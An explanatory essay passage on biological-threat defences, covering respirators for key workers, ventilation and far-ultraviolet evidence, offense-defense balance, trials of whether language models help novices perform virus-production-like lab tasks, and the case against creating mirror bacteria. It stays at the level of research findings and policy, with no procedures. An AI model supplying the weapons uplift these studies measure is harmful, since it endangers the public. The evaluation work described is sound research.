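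Society could keep working even if only some people had this protection. Esvelt calculates that about 10% of Americans provide food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufactured goods. Giving each of these 34 million people a $50 respirator would cost $1.7 billion, but powered respirators comfortable enough to wear all day would cost much more. In 2022 Esvelt thought that nobody had developed good enough equipment, and that even the best-prepared countries lacked adequate protection for most key workers.

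Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues (2022) compared infections in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that mechanical ventilation reduced a pupil's risk of catching COVID-19 by at least 74%. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the schools may explain some of the effect. Esvelt notes that aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but that doing the same in ordinary buildings would be expensive and often noisy.

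*Far-ultraviolet light* may be a cheaper way to get a similar result. It kills germs in the air, but the outermost layers of skin and eyes absorb it before it reaches living cells. According to Esvelt, a dose of 1–2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of germs. The American guideline he cites for skin allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about one millijoule a minute, enough to kill 90% every minute or two. Esvelt hopes to kill 90% within seconds, which would require much brighter light than the guideline allows for a full working day, so he prioritises long-term safety studies.

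In a room-sized test chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-ultraviolet lamps removed 98% of airborne bacteria within five minutes. It is harder to show that germicidal lamps keep people healthy. In a randomised trial in Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) recorded about 9% fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps, a difference that could be due to chance. Lamps can clean the air only in rooms that have them, so residents may still catch infections elsewhere.

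Modest measures can still stop an outbreak when combined. If each case causes three others, two independent measures that each halve transmission cut that number to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Esvelt thinks employers would have reason to pay for such measures even without an attack, because common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017. Government money may be harder to get. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a rebuilding.tech paper that argues for more spending on physical defences, objects that rules restrict what the US programme for medical countermeasures can fund.

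Better defence could also make states more willing to use biological weapons against each other. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* imagines a country that has never used its contagious weapons because the disease would spread back across the border. When its neighbour builds an impenetrable wall, that danger disappears. The example is a fair warning about defences that isolate a population, but it applies less to clean air and early detection, which don't protect the attacker. A destructive group that doesn't mind dying was never deterred by the risk of infection.

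### Whether AI helps novices

AI could weaken the defenders' advantage in knowledge by teaching laboratory skills to people who lack them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus.

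Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

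Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

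Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task novices found hardest, and the novices may not have known enough to notice.

The trial probably understates some difficulties and overstates others. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. But they were beginners with only four hours of AI training, and a skilled attacker might get much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as an estimate of the worst case.

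Researchers do not appear to have published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models. Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies suggest that AI helped much more with knowledge than with practical work.

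In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that practical skill is a reliable barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult skills alone. But one case can't show how many others tried and failed, and growing living things may be harder to learn than chemistry. Aum's failure is some evidence that practical skill is a barrier, though it happened before AI assistants existed.

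### Mirror bacteria

The best defence against some biological dangers may be not to create them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, although some scientists hoped to, partly to learn how life works.

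In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. The scientists recommended that nobody create them, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

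The danger from mirror bacteria is a prediction, since none exist to test. Some critics think the bacteria would struggle to find food or that immune systems would cope better than the warning suggests. But releasing one to find out might be impossible to undo, so the uncertainty is a reason to wait.

Filters and ultraviolet light would still work against mirror bacteria, because neither depends on whether a germ's molecules are mirrored. Protecting everyone this way would be extremely expensive. Carl Shulman guesses that, with years of warning, some rich countries could live under the conditions of a maximum-security laboratory, but only by devoting most of their economic output to the change, as in the Second World War. Mirror bacteria might also infect crops and livestock, and farming would be especially expensive to protect because it needs so much land.

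Restraint is more likely to work for mirror bacteria than for most dangerous technologies. The 38 scientists thought that making them was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major advances, so a destructive group probably couldn't do it unless capable actors had done the earlier work. They also saw no need to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Society would therefore lose fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria, whereas a ban on AI that designs proteins would also block many new treatments.
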